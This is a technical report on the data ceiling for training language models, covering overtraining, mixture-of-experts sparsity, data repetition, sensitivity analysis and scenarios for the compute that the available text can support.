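All of these estimates minimise training compute alone. Running the finished model also takes compute, about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it processes or generates. A smaller model trained on more text can match the loss of a larger one and needs less compute each time it is used.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out the best trade-off. If the model will process I tokens in use, its total cost is

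6ND + 2NI

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" finds the number of parameters N and training tokens D that minimise the total compute for training and use at a fixed loss. For a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text saves 17 percent of the total compute. For the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. This saves 28 percent and raises the tokens per parameter by a factor of 6.3.

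When the two exponents in the loss law are equal, the trade-off has a simple solution. Overtraining by a factor of r is the cheapest choice when

I = 3D × (r^a − 1)

With an exponent of 0.35, fivefold overtraining is best if the model will process about 2.3 times as many tokens in use as in training, or about 900 trillion for a model trained on 400 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. At that rate, 900 trillion tokens would take 20 years, but the rate is out of date and excludes the text the models process as input.

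Overtraining works only if small models keep improving with more text. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling across the whole range, although only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. At high ratios, loss fell more slowly than a law fitted to ordinary runs would predict, so the savings they calculated may be too high for extreme overtraining. Their calculation also relies on constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected.

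*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists practical reasons to train a smaller model on more tokens, namely customer adoption, ease of deployment and the memory limits of the chips that run the model. It adds that compute budgets are often flexible, since a developer can keep training for longer. Its example is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. For similar compute, the usual rule would suggest about 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens.

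The largest models tend to be closer to compute-optimal. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta overtrained Llama 3 8B by a factor of almost 100 but the 70-billion-parameter version by only 10. Extra training costs more for a larger model. Czech and colleagues observe that developers still often train their largest models near the optimum, which is a good reason to calculate the main ceiling without assuming overtraining.

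### The ceiling for an overtrained model

Villalobos and colleagues considered fivefold overtraining a reasonable choice for future models. At k = 100, what this means depends on whether the developer keeps the compute or the text fixed.

| Run | Tokens | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, k = 20 | 400 trillion | 20 trillion | 4.8e28 |
| Overtrained, same compute | 894 trillion | 8.9 trillion | 4.8e28 |
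| Overtrained, same text | 400 trillion | 4 trillion | 9.6e27 |

Fivefold overtraining with the same compute raises the number of tokens by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and lowers the number of parameters by the same factor. With the same amount of text, the model has a fifth of the parameters and takes a fifth of the compute to train. The data ceiling assumes a fixed amount of text, so fivefold overtraining lowers the ceiling to a fifth of its value, or 9.6e27 FLOP, which is only about ten times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

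Villalobos and colleagues give a lower ceiling, about 6e27 FLOP. At 100 tokens per parameter, that corresponds to about 320 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion, and they don't explain the difference. They expect overtrained models to use up the stock a year earlier, but with 7 percent annual growth, the stock would still be about 374 trillion tokens then, and the ceiling would be 8.4e27 FLOP.

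The lower ceiling also comes with a slightly worse model. Under the refitted loss law, going from 20 trillion to 4 trillion parameters on the same 400 trillion tokens raises the loss by about 0.009. In exchange, the developer gets a model that costs a fifth as much to run.

Fivefold overtraining means using five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, so a higher optimal ratio lowers this ceiling further. If the Llama 3 scaling law is right and the optimal ratio near the ceiling is 62 to 67 tokens per parameter, fivefold overtraining would use 310 to 335, and 400 trillion tokens would support a run of only about 3e27 FLOP.

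## What changes when only part of the model works on each token?

The ceiling of 5e28 FLOP is for dense models, but most leading models with a published design are now sparse, with only some of their parameters active on each token. For the same compute, a sparse model does best with fewer active parameters and more text than a dense model. This lowers the ceiling in FLOP, perhaps to about 8e27. But each FLOP improves a sparse model more, and on one reading of the evidence the two effects cancel, so the same text supports a model of about the same quality. The effects are less likely to cancel when developers repeat the text, because sparse models overfit sooner.

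### How a sparse model uses its parameters

Each layer of a language model usually has an attention step and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A sparse model replaces the feed-forward network with a set of parallel networks called experts. A small component called the router scores every expert for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model. Developers usually add a penalty to the loss to stop the router from sending most tokens to the same few experts.

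The experts that the router doesn't choose do no work on the token, so training compute depends on the active parameters alone:

C = 6 × active parameters × D

How much a model can store depends more on its total number of parameters than on the number active for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, so training it takes about a tenth as much compute per token as training a dense model of the same total size.

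The share of active parameters is larger than the share of active experts, because every token uses the attention parameters. In one design that Jha and colleagues tested, each token uses 4 of 64 experts, or 1 in 16. The version with 1 billion active parameters has 8.5 billion in total, so more than a tenth of its parameters are active.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues call sparse designs standard in state-of-the-art systems, and give Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as examples. Developers train these models on a great deal of text for each active parameter. Qwen3-235B-A22B's 36 trillion training tokens come to about 1,600 per active parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay by Vladimir Nesov on the forum LessWrong, gives 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, or about 2,400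 for each of its 17 billion active parameters. These ratios are a poor guide to the compute-optimal ratio, because developers overtrain models of this size to reduce the cost of running them.

### The best ratio at a fixed compute budget

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0 to 98 percent of their experts inactive, on budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP. For each budget, they fitted a surface relating loss to model size and sparsity, the share of experts that are inactive. At every budget, greater sparsity lowered the loss, raised the compute-optimal number of total parameters and reduced the compute-optimal number of active parameters. With compute fixed, a model with fewer active parameters can train on more tokens.

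Nesov read the size of this effect off their plots. At 1e21 FLOP, he put the best number of active parameters at 2.9 billion for a dense model and 1.3 billion for a model with 1 in 20 experts active. With 2.2 times fewer active parameters, the same compute covers 2.2 times more tokens, so tokens per active parameter rise about fivefold. He estimated by interpolation that the rise is threefold with 1 in 8 experts active and sixfold with 1 in 32.

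A dense model with 2.9 billion parameters trained with 1e21 FLOP uses about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the usual rule. On Nesov's reading, the optimal ratios for the sparse models would then be about 60 and 120 tokens per parameter. Nesov's own figures are 120 and 240 because he starts from the 40 tokens per parameter in Meta's Llama 3 report, a figure that Czech and colleagues lowered to about 16 in their reanalysis.

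The text of *Parameters vs FLOPs* confirms the direction of the effect but doesn't give these multiples. They can be roughly checked using the paper's fitted loss law, which includes sparsity and whose constants the text does give. The next table compares Nesov's reading of the plots with the values that minimise the loss predicted by this law at 1e21 FLOP. The calculation treats the share of active experts as the share of active parameters. The compute gain is the compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss, divided by the compute the sparse model uses.

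| Experts active | Rise in tokens per active parameter, Nesov | Same, fitted law | Compute gain, Nesov | Same, fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 in 32 | 6 | 2.1 | 6 | 13 |

So the fitted law implies a smaller need for text and a larger gain in compute than the plots do. Neither is clearly right. The plots are closer to the measurements, but Nesov had to interpolate between them. The law explained 99 percent of the variation among the runs used to fit it, but only 68 percent among the sparsest runs, which Abnar and colleagues had held back as a test. The law also can't be extended to the ceiling, because its best ratio for dense models halves from 28 tokens per parameter at 1e21 FLOP to 14 at 1.3e22, a much faster fall than the dense studies found.

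### A lower ceiling for a similar model

At 120 tokens per active parameter, 400 trillion effective tokens support a run of

6 × (4e14)² / 120 = 8e27 FLOP

The sparse run uses 8e27 FLOP, a sixth of the dense ceiling of 4.8e28 FLOP. But if each sparse FLOP is worth six dense ones, the run is equivalent to a dense run at that ceiling.

Suppose sparsity multiplies the best number of tokens per active parameter by m and makes each FLOP worth g dense FLOPs. The raw compute ceiling then falls by a factor of m, and its dense equivalent is multiplied by g/m. On Nesov's reading, g and m are both about 3 at a sparsity of 1 in 8 and about 6 at 1 in 32, so the dense equivalent stays about the same.

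| Experts active | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Raw ceiling (FLOP) | Dense equivalent (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 20 trillion | 4.8e28 | 4.8e28 |
| 1 in 8 | 60 | 6.7 trillion | 1.6e28 | 4.8e28 |
| 1 in 32 | 120 | 3.3 trillion | 8e27 | 4.8e28 |
| 1 in 32, starting from a dense ratio of 40 | 240 | 1.7 trillion | 4e27 | 2.4e28 |

A sparse model needs less compute to reach a given loss but about the same amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15 trillion tokens with 4e25 FLOP. Nesov estimates that a sparse model with 70 billion active parameters and 2 trillion in total would match Llama's loss with 6e24 FLOP but would still need 15 trillion tokens.

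Under the fitted law, the effects don't cancel exactly. A compute-optimal dense run of 1e21 FLOP uses about 68 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 2.27. With the same text and 1 in 32 experts active, the best sparse ratio gives a loss of 2.16. A dense model would need about 105 billion tokens and three times the compute to match that. If this held at large scale, sparsity would raise the model quality that a fixed stock of text can support, even though the compute ceiling fell. But the law was fitted to runs of at most 1e21 FLOP, and the sparse ceiling is eight million times larger.

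The cancellation also assumes that the developer can make the model as large as necessary. At the ceiling, the model has 3.3 trillion active parameters. With 1 in 32 active, it has about 107 trillion in total, which take up about 213 terabytes in a 16-bit format. Holding one copy would take about 1,500 Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, and training needs several times more memory. Abnar and colleagues counted only FLOP, leaving out memory use and data movement between chips, which could grow with sparsity.

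If memory limits the total size, sparsity costs text. Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared sparse and dense models with the same total parameters and the same training compute. Among models with 2 billion parameters, the best result came with about 20 percent of them active. This model beat the dense one, but needed 4.6 times as much text. It was still slightly worse than a dense model trained with 1.8 times the compute, so the extra text gained less than a factor of 1.8. (On practical tests, a 7-billion-parameter sparse model did better, and outperformed a dense one trained with nearly twice the compute.)

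Li, Lo and colleagues found the same optimum of about 20 percent at 7 billion parameters, whereas *Parameters vs FLOPs*, by Abnar and colleagues, reports that the best sparsity rises with total size. Li, Lo and colleagues suspect that the larger models in that study were undertrained, because they put its budget for models of up to 30 billion parameters at only 1e20 FLOP. The study's largest budgets were actually ten times that, similar to those of Li, Lo and colleagues' own 2-billion-parameter models, but still small for 30 billion parameters.

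A developer with plenty of compute can add inactive parameters without reducing the active ones. Instead of the dense Llama 3.1 405B, Meta could have trained a model with 400 billion active parameters and 8 trillion in total on the same 15 trillion tokens. The compute would be about the same, and the extra capacity should lower the loss. Such a run makes better use of scarce text, though it isn't compute-optimal for a sparse model. By the same logic, a sparse run of 4.8e28 FLOP on 400 trillion tokens is possible and should beat the dense one. Nesov accepts that a model with 90 percent of its experts inactive would do better here than a dense one, but he suspects that 98 percent might do worse than 90 percent when text is scarce.

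### Lower loss without better reasoning

The comparison of sparse and dense FLOP is based on loss, but two models with the same loss can be good at different things. Nakamura and colleagues trained sparse models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, scientific writing and code. When they added experts and kept the number of active ones fixed, the training loss always fell. Scores also rose on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved up to a point and then got worse.

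In one study, models that used more compute per token reasoned better than others with the same training loss. Reasoning was also best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, while scores on memory tests improved with fewer. Neither reinforcement learning after pre-training nor extra compute when answering removed the difference. Abnar and colleagues similarly found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss.

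A sparse run that matches the loss of a dense run of 4.8e28 FLOP may therefore do worse on reasoning. The model with 107 trillion total parameters would have fewer than 4 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per total parameter, 400 trillion tokens support 20 trillion parameters, the same size as the dense model at the ceiling. With 1 in 8 of those parameters active, the run would take 6e27 FLOP, and with 1 in 32 it would take 1.5e27. However, the figure of 20 comes from models trained on 125 billion tokens, and Nakamura and colleagues found that the best design for mathematics becomes denser as the number of active parameters grows.

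### Sparse models overfit sooner

The ceiling assumes 400 trillion effective tokens, which already includes a fourfold gain from repetition based on experiments with dense models. Jha and colleagues tested whether sparse models benefit as much, using models with 80 million, 200 million or 1 billion active parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per active parameter, counting repeats, and varied the amount of unique text so that the model saw it between 1 and 1,024 times.

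Dense models began to get slightly worse at 8 passes, while sparse models with the same number of active parameters began to get worse at 4. The sparse models still performed better than the dense ones up to 16 passes, but worse at 32. The next table gives the average loss on 11 collections of held-out text for models with 80 million active parameters.

| Model | One pass | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
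| Dense | 4.81 | 5.48 |
| Sparse, 1 in 16 experts active | 4.46 | 6.32 |

The damage from repetition depends mainly on a model's total parameters. A dense model with 194 million parameters was about as sensitive to repetition as sparse models with 158 million and 244 million in total, though the sparse models had only 80 million active on each token. The pattern was similar for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles.

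Part of the cause may be that each expert sees the same small share of the text repeatedly. In models with 80 million active parameters, the router's choices settled early. A tenth of the way through training, 60 percent of tokens already had the same top expert as at the previous check, and by the end more than 95 percent did. Experts also became more specialised with repetition. Increasing the number of passes over the text from 1 to 32 multiplied the damage from removing one expert by 1.1 in a model with 16 experts and by 2.3 in a model with 128.

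Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the model to zero during training, greatly reduced the overfitting. So did masking, which sets the whole output of an expert or a layer to zero for some tokens. With strong regularisation of this kind, sparse models beat dense ones even after more than 64 passes, although no method fully matched training on fresh text. Dropout made the experts less specialised but didn't make the router less settled, so overfitting seems to come more from what the experts learn than from the routing. Weight decay had no measurable effect, but Jha and colleagues tested it only up to a strength of 0.4, whereas Lovelace and colleagues got their large reductions in overfitting from strengths of 1.0 and above.

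Other evidence is more favourable to sparse models. Li, Lo and colleagues found that sparse models with 7 billion total parameters could train on the same text twice with little loss in quality, while further passes made them worse. Even so, the sparse models with about 20 percent of their parameters active had a lower error than dense models with the same unique text, total parameters and compute. The average error did not show all the damage from repetition. After fine-tuning, the model trained on repeated text scored 24.6 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would score, while the model trained on fresh text scored 32.9 percent.

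*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse training delays the diminishing returns from repeating text. Its experiments covered up to 16 passes over at most 2.6 billion unique tokens, with up to 94 percent sparsity. For a fixed amount of text, loss was lowest at about 50 percent sparsity, but the most compute-efficient sparsity was higher and grew with the amount of text.

The studies may disagree because they held different things equal. Jha and colleagues matched active parameters, so their sparse models had more total parameters and more room to memorise. Li, Lo and colleagues matched total parameters, so sparsity reduced the number of active parameters without adding capacity. If *When Data Is Scarce* also matched total parameters, its result is compatible with the other two. All three suggest that extreme sparsity is a poor choice when unique text is scarce, at least without strong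 regularisation.

The ceiling would be much lower if sparse models tolerated less repetition. If a sparse model could make only two useful passes over 100 trillion unique tokens, it would have at most 200 trillion effective tokens. At 120 tokens per active parameter, the ceiling would be 2e27 FLOP. That is equivalent to about 1.2e28 dense FLOP, a quarter of the dense ceiling. Dropout or masking could recover some of the lost compute.

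### Could a run of 5e28 FLOP repeat its text 30 times?

Nesov expected data centres built around 2028 to allow training runs of 5e28 FLOP. At 240 tokens per active parameter, such a run would process 1,400 trillion tokens. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that reaching this total by repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times might work somewhat, "but probably not that well", and predicts that developers will put the compute to other uses, such as training on video.

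He has also described a more extreme run of the same size, in which he raised the ratio to about 700 tokens per active parameter to allow for sparsity, repetition and the growth in compute. The model would have 3.5 trillion active parameters out of 110 trillion in total, and would process about 2.5e15 tokens, perhaps 80 trillion repeated 30 times. These figures match the size of the run, since 6 × 3.5 trillion × 2.4e15 is about 5e28 FLOP.

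Thirty passes look like too many, even for a dense model. Under the exponential law with s = 15.4, they are equivalent to training on 14 times as many unique tokens, or about 1,100 trillion, which is less than half of what the run processes. Thirty is also well above Chai and Xiong's critical number of passes, which was at most 12.

One of Jha and colleagues' experiments with sparse models comes close to Nesov's example, though at a far smaller scale. When they raised the number of processed tokens to 80 per active parameter, the effects of repetition hardly changed. At that ratio, a model with 244 million total parameters trained for 32 passes has about 0.8 unique tokens per total parameter, compared with 0.7 over 30 passes in Nesov's run. At that level of repetition, an unregularised sparse model had already lost its advantage over a dense one.

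Lovelace and colleagues' one-constant penalty leads to the same conclusion if N stands for total parameters. With ordinary weight decay, the penalty then adds about 0.9 to the loss of Nesov's run, far more than the extra passes could reduce it. If N stands for active parameters, the penalty adds only about 0.03. The law comes from small dense models, so neither number is a forecast, but total parameters fit Jha and colleagues' results better.

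The ratio of 700 is also doubtful. Repetition should lower the best number of tokens per parameter, as it did in Chai and Xiong's dense models. Nesov himself has argued that when text is scarce, the best model has more active parameters than it would if text were unlimited. With four passes over 80 trillion tokens, a run of 5e28 FLOP would process 320 trillion tokens and need 26 trillion active parameters. If 1 in 8 parameters were active, the model would have about 200 trillion in total, nearly twice as many as in his example.

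## Which assumption moves the ceiling most?

The size of the raw stock moves the ceiling most. Varying it across its published range changes the ceiling by a factor of about 260. Varying the usable share, the gain from repetition and the number of tokens per parameter together, from their worst values to their best, changes it by a factor of about 220.

All four assumptions fit into one formula:

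C = 6 × (raw stock × usable share × repetition gain)² / k

The product in brackets is the number of effective tokens, and k is the number of tokens per parameter. With 510 trillion raw tokens, a usable share of 20 percent and a gain of 4, there are 408 trillion effective tokens. With k = 20, the formula then gives the published ceiling of 5e28 FLOP.

The formula squares the bracket, so raising any of its three factors by 10 percent raises the ceiling by 21 percent, and lowering any of them by 10 percent lowers the ceiling by 19 percent. Raising k by 10 percent lowers the ceiling by 9 percent. The ceiling is therefore equally sensitive to a small percentage error in any of the three factors, which differ only in how large their errors might be.

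### One assumption at a time

The next table starts from the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale: 520 trillion raw tokens, a usable share of 20 percent, a gain of 3.9 and 45 tokens per parameter. These values give a ceiling of 2.2e28 FLOP. Each row changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Range | Ceiling at first value (FLOP) | Ceiling at second value (FLOP) | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
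| Raw stock | 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens | 1.4e27 | 3.5e29 | 260 times |
| Usable share | 10 to 40 percent | 5.5e27 | 8.8e28 | 16 times |
| Repetition gain | 3 to 5 | 1.3e28 | 3.7e28 | 2.8 times |
| Repetition gain, wider range | 3 to 15 | 1.3e28 | 3.3e29 | 25 times |
| Tokens per parameter (k) | 20 to 100 | 4.9e28 | 9.8e27 | 5 times |

Of the estimates used to calculate the raw stock, the number of web pages moves the ceiling most. Its range alone changes the ceiling by a factor of 144, compared with a factor of 6 for bytes per token and less than 2 for text per page.

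The low end of the range for k is an empirical quantity, the compute-optimal ratio of about 20, while the high end reflects a choice to overtrain fivefold. Estimates of the optimal ratio alone run from 14 to 67. That range is about as wide proportionally, but its geometric midpoint is 31 instead of 45, so using it would raise the central ceiling to 3.2e28 FLOP.

The formula also leaves out growth in the stock. Four years of growth at the rates Villalobos and colleagues assumed would multiply the ceiling by a factor of 1 to 2.1, so the choice of year matters less than any assumption in the table.

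### Combining the ranges

The overall range is much wider than the 260-fold swing. The ceiling is 9e25 FLOP with all four assumptions at their least favourable values, and 5e30 FLOP, or 58,000 times higher, with all four at their most favourable. Either combination is very unlikely if the errors are independent.

The combined range below is this report's own calculation from the published ranges. It treats each factor as log-normal, as Villalobos and colleagues did for the quantities they observed, and each range as a 95 percent interval. They gave 95 percent intervals for the raw stock and the usable share, but for the other two ranges this is an extra assumption.

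Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, so the variances of independent errors add. The logarithm of each assumption's swing is the width of its interval in powers of ten, and squaring that width gives the assumption's contribution to the variance.

| Assumption | Width in powers of ten | Width squared | Share of variance | Top of range divided by bottom, without this uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
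| Raw stock | 2.42 | 5.84 | 73 percent | 29 |
| Usable share | 1.20 | 1.45 | 18 percent | 360 |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.70 | 0.49 | 6 percent | 540 |
| Repetition gain, 3 to 5 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 2 percent | 620 |

The squares add up to 7.98, which has a square root of 2.82, so the top of the combined range is 10^2.82, or about 670, times the bottom. Centring the range on 2.2e28 FLOP on a log scale gives a 95 percent range of 9e26 to 6e29 FLOP.

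The last column shows how far the range would narrow with better measurements. An exact count of the raw stock would shrink it from a factor of 670 to a factor of 29. Exact values for the other three assumptions, with the raw stock still uncertain, would only shrink it to 260. Most of the uncertainty about the raw stock comes from the number of pages, which therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance in the ceiling. A search company could probably settle that number by counting the pages in its own index.

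Fixing k at 20, as the published ceiling does, raises the centre to 4.9e28 and gives a range of 2e27 to 1e30, somewhat wider than the published uncertainty. Multiplying the factors gives a 90 percent interval of 110 to 1,500 trillion effective tokens, centred on 405 trillion, while Villalobos and colleagues' summary gives 100 to 1,000 trillion, centred on 300 trillion. Part of the difference may come from the gain from repetition, which is 2 to 5 times in the summary and 3 to 5 times here. Using 2 to 5 lowers the centre to 330 trillion.

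The order of the assumptions ranked below the raw stock depends on capping the gain from repetition at 5. If that gain ranged from 3 to 15 instead, repetition would account for 20 percent of the variance and the usable share for 15 percent. The central estimate of the ceiling would rise to 6.6e28 FLOP, with a range of 2e27 to 2e30.

An example in Epoch AI's August 2024 study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, shows how much a generous gain from repeating text can raise the ceiling. For the high end of the data supply, the example starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of web text, which double by 2030. Filtering removes 80 percent, and the model makes ten passes over the rest. Counting all ten passes in full gives 8,000 trillion effective tokens of text, or a ceiling of 1.9e31 FLOP at k = 20. (The example also includes images and video, which triple the number of tokens.) Under the decay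 law that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, ten passes are worth 7.8 times the unique text, which lowers the ceiling to 1.2e31 FLOP. A gain of 5 would lower it to 4.8e30 FLOP.

For a developer who can only use Common Crawl, the usable share replaces the raw stock as the largest source of uncertainty. The usable share accounts for half of the variance and the raw stock for a quarter, because the published interval for the raw stock is much narrower in this case. The central estimate of the ceiling is then 2e27 FLOP, with a range of 3e26 to 1.5e28.

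### Assumptions that move together

The calculation so far assumes that errors in the factors are independent. That is reasonable for the raw stock, which doesn't depend on how anyone trains a model, but the other three factors depend partly on decisions that developers make together.

Filtering and repetition are the most clearly linked assumptions. A developer who wants to process 400 trillion tokens needs four passes over 100 trillion unique tokens, but eight if a stricter filter leaves only 50 trillion. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stricter filtering justifies the extra passes by comparing RefinedWeb-style text with DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered tenth of it. Ten passes over the smaller collection gave better results on 22 tasks than one pass over the larger one, at several compute budgets.

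That result depended on weight decay. For models with 12.6 billion parameters, making ten passes over the data instead of one, with the same total number of tokens processed, lowered the average score from 0.550 to 0.489. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. The best weight decay rose roughly with the square root of the number of passes.

The formula cannot fully represent this result, because it counts good and mediocre tokens equally. Keeping a tenth of the text would cut the ceiling to a hundredth if the gain stayed the same. With a gain of 7.8 from ten passes, the ceiling would fall by only about 40 percent, but the model in the experiment turned out better.

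*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found a similar pattern in German, where much less text is available. In its experiments, models trained repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered collection stayed clearly ahead of models trained on a random sample, even though the random sample still supplied new text. Doubling a 1-billion-parameter model's training on the filtered collection, from 100 to 200 billion tokens, raised its average score by 2.08 points, more than twice the gain for a 350-million-parameter model.

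Neither experiment shows that a strict filter is best at the ceiling. In both, the comparison model trained on its larger collection only once or still had unused text, while a developer at the ceiling would repeat the larger collection too. Fang and colleagues expected that when text is much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over the larger collection would probably beat many passes over the smaller one. They also found that better text can't usefully be repeated more times, so a strict filter leads to more passes without making each pass more valuable.

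Even so, the usable share and the gain should tend to move in opposite directions. One of Jha and colleagues' experiments also gives slight evidence of this. Dense models seemed to deteriorate faster with repetition when at least half of their text was unfiltered, though sparse models deteriorated at about the same rate whatever the filter. If a usable share of 10 percent goes with a gain of 5 and a share of 40 percent with a gain of 3, the two together move the ceiling by a factor of 5.8. With the gain held fixed, the same change in usable share moves it by a factor of 16.

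Using a single gain for the whole stock is a simplification. Fang and colleagues got good results by repeating the best documents up to four times and including weaker ones less often, which makes filtering and repetition one decision for each document. The effect of repetition may also depend on the surrounding text. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated academic papers with web text that the model saw only once, repetition did less harm the smaller the share of papers. Mixing code with web text did not have this benefit. A run at the ceiling would have little fresh text to mix in, so gains measured on mixtures with fresh text may be too high.

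Fang and colleagues found that text can usefully be repeated more times when models train on more tokens per parameter, and Chai and Xiong's critical number of passes also rose with that ratio. Overtraining may therefore lower the ceiling less than the formula suggests. Raising k from 20 to 100 divides the ceiling by 5, but if the gain from repetition also rises from 3 to 5, the ceiling falls by a factor of only 1.8. This effect is uncertain, because Jha and colleagues saw little change between 20 and 80 tokens per active parameter.

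Sparsity lowers the ceiling because it raises k and probably reduces the useful gain. If 1 in 32 experts is active and only two passes are useful, the ceiling falls to 1/24 of the published value.

The next table shows how much each link would change the combined range if its two assumptions were perfectly correlated. The number of tokens from the same text and the number of tokens per parameter rise together because both depend on the choice of tokenizer.

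| Link | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|
| None | 670 |
| A stricter filter goes with a higher repetition gain | 420 |
| More tokens per parameter go with a higher repetition gain | 520 |
| More tokens from the same text go with more tokens per parameter | 540 |
| Sparsity raises tokens per parameter and lowers the repetition gain | 860 |

Uncertainty about the size of the raw text stock accounts for nearly three-quarters of the variance in the ceiling. Even if every other step in the calculation were known exactly, the range would therefore narrow by less than a factor of two. The assumption about sparsity changes the central estimate more than the width of the range.

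### Three scenarios

Unlike the independent calculation, a scenario can combine choices that a developer might plausibly make together. The three scenarios below are illustrations, not probabilistic forecasts.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stock (trillion tokens) | 255 | 510 | 1,150 |
| Usable share | 20 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Unique tokens (trillion) | 51 | 102 | 460 |
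| Repetition gain | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Effective tokens (trillion) | 102 | 306 | 1,380 |
| Tokens per parameter | 120, active only | 30 | 20 |
| Ceiling (FLOP) | 5e26 | 1.9e28 | 5.7e29 |

In the low scenario, the web is half the size of the central estimate, as the result counts on Google's ordinary search page would imply. The developer trains a sparse model with 1 in 32 experts active and gets only a twofold gain from repeating the text. If each sparse FLOP is worth six dense ones, the ceiling is equivalent to 3e27 dense FLOP.

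The middle scenario uses the central estimate of the raw stock and a dense model. The gain of 3 has good experimental support, and 30 tokens per parameter is near the middle of the estimates for compute-optimal training.

In the high scenario, only 20 percent of the web is in English, which makes the raw stock 2.25 times larger. The developer uses a loose filter and trains a dense model at the usual ratio. The gain from repeating text stays at 3, since a loose filter leaves less reason to repeat it. The resulting ceiling is 5.7e29, but it would be 3.2e29 if the weaker half of the text were only half as useful as the rest.

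The low ceiling is 36 times lower than the middle one, mostly because of the model's design. Halving the amount of web text divides the ceiling by 4, while the higher k and the lower gain together divide it by 9. The raw stock is the largest source of uncertainty, but a developer's choices can matter more in a particular case. The gap between the middle and high scenarios comes almost entirely from the stock of text.

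The low ceiling is about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and half the estimated total for GPT-6 Astra. If this scenario is right, the largest runs have already reached the limit for compute-optimal sparse training. The available figures aren't enough to confirm this, because neither company has published how many parameters its model uses on each token.

### Has anyone already passed the lowest estimate?

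The lowest ceiling within the published ranges comes from assuming 130 trillion raw tokens, a usable share of 10 percent, a gain of 3 and 100 tokens per parameter. That leaves 13 trillion unique tokens, or 39 trillion effective ones, which would be enough to train a model with 390 billion parameters using 9e25 FLOP.

A stock of only 13 trillion usable tokens is implausible because existing datasets are already larger. Epoch AI lists 16 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, 30 trillion for the Llama 4 models and 36 trillion for Qwen3-235B-A22B. Alibaba would have needed the equivalent of almost three copies of the entire stock to train Qwen3. Repeats and machine-written text may account for some of that, but a compute-optimal dense run on 36 trillion tokens would take 3.9e26 FLOP, four times the lowest corner.

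(The same list gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its listed compute of 4.9e24 FLOP would then imply only about 5 billion active parameters. The figure is probably an estimate worked back from the compute, so it says little about how much distinct text OpenAI had.)

The largest runs also suggest that the lowest corner is too low. Mohri and colleagues put the compute for frontier pre-training at about 5e26 FLOP, more than five times the ceiling at that corner. This alone doesn't prove that more text exists, because a run can exceed the ceiling by using compute inefficiently. But a dense model trained with 5e26 FLOP on 39 trillion tokens would have 2.1 trillion parameters, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is close to the usual optimum. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same compute would need 91 trillion tokens. Either the developer had more text than the lowest corner allows,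 or it used far fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. Either way, at least one of the four low values is wrong.

Ruling out this corner hardly narrows the range, because the independent calculation already gives a ceiling of 9e25 or less a probability of about 1 in 2,000, and a ceiling below 3.9e26 less than 1 percent. Published datasets are still too small to test the upper end. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are less than a tenth of the 405 trillion effective tokens at the centre of the range.

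## Can a training run usefully go past the ceiling?

A training run can usefully go past the ceiling of 5e28 FLOP for a while. Beyond that point, text no longer grows in step with compute, but a developer can still use extra compute to train a larger model on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. Under the refitted loss law, a run with ten times the ceiling's compute would get about nine-tenths of the improvement that unlimited text would allow. Developers can also add data other than public text, or use compute for reinforcement learning, which trains the model on text it generates itself.

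### A larger model on the same text

At the ceiling, a model with 20 trillion parameters trains on 400 trillion effective tokens. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the part of its loss that depends on model size is 0.0114, and the part that depends on the amount of text is 0.0095. A larger model trained on the same text would reduce only the first part.

The next table compares two developers who go past this point. One has no more text and puts all the extra compute into parameters. The other has unlimited text and raises parameters and tokens together, at 20 tokens per parameter. The last column gives the compute the second developer would need to match the first, as a multiple of the ceiling.

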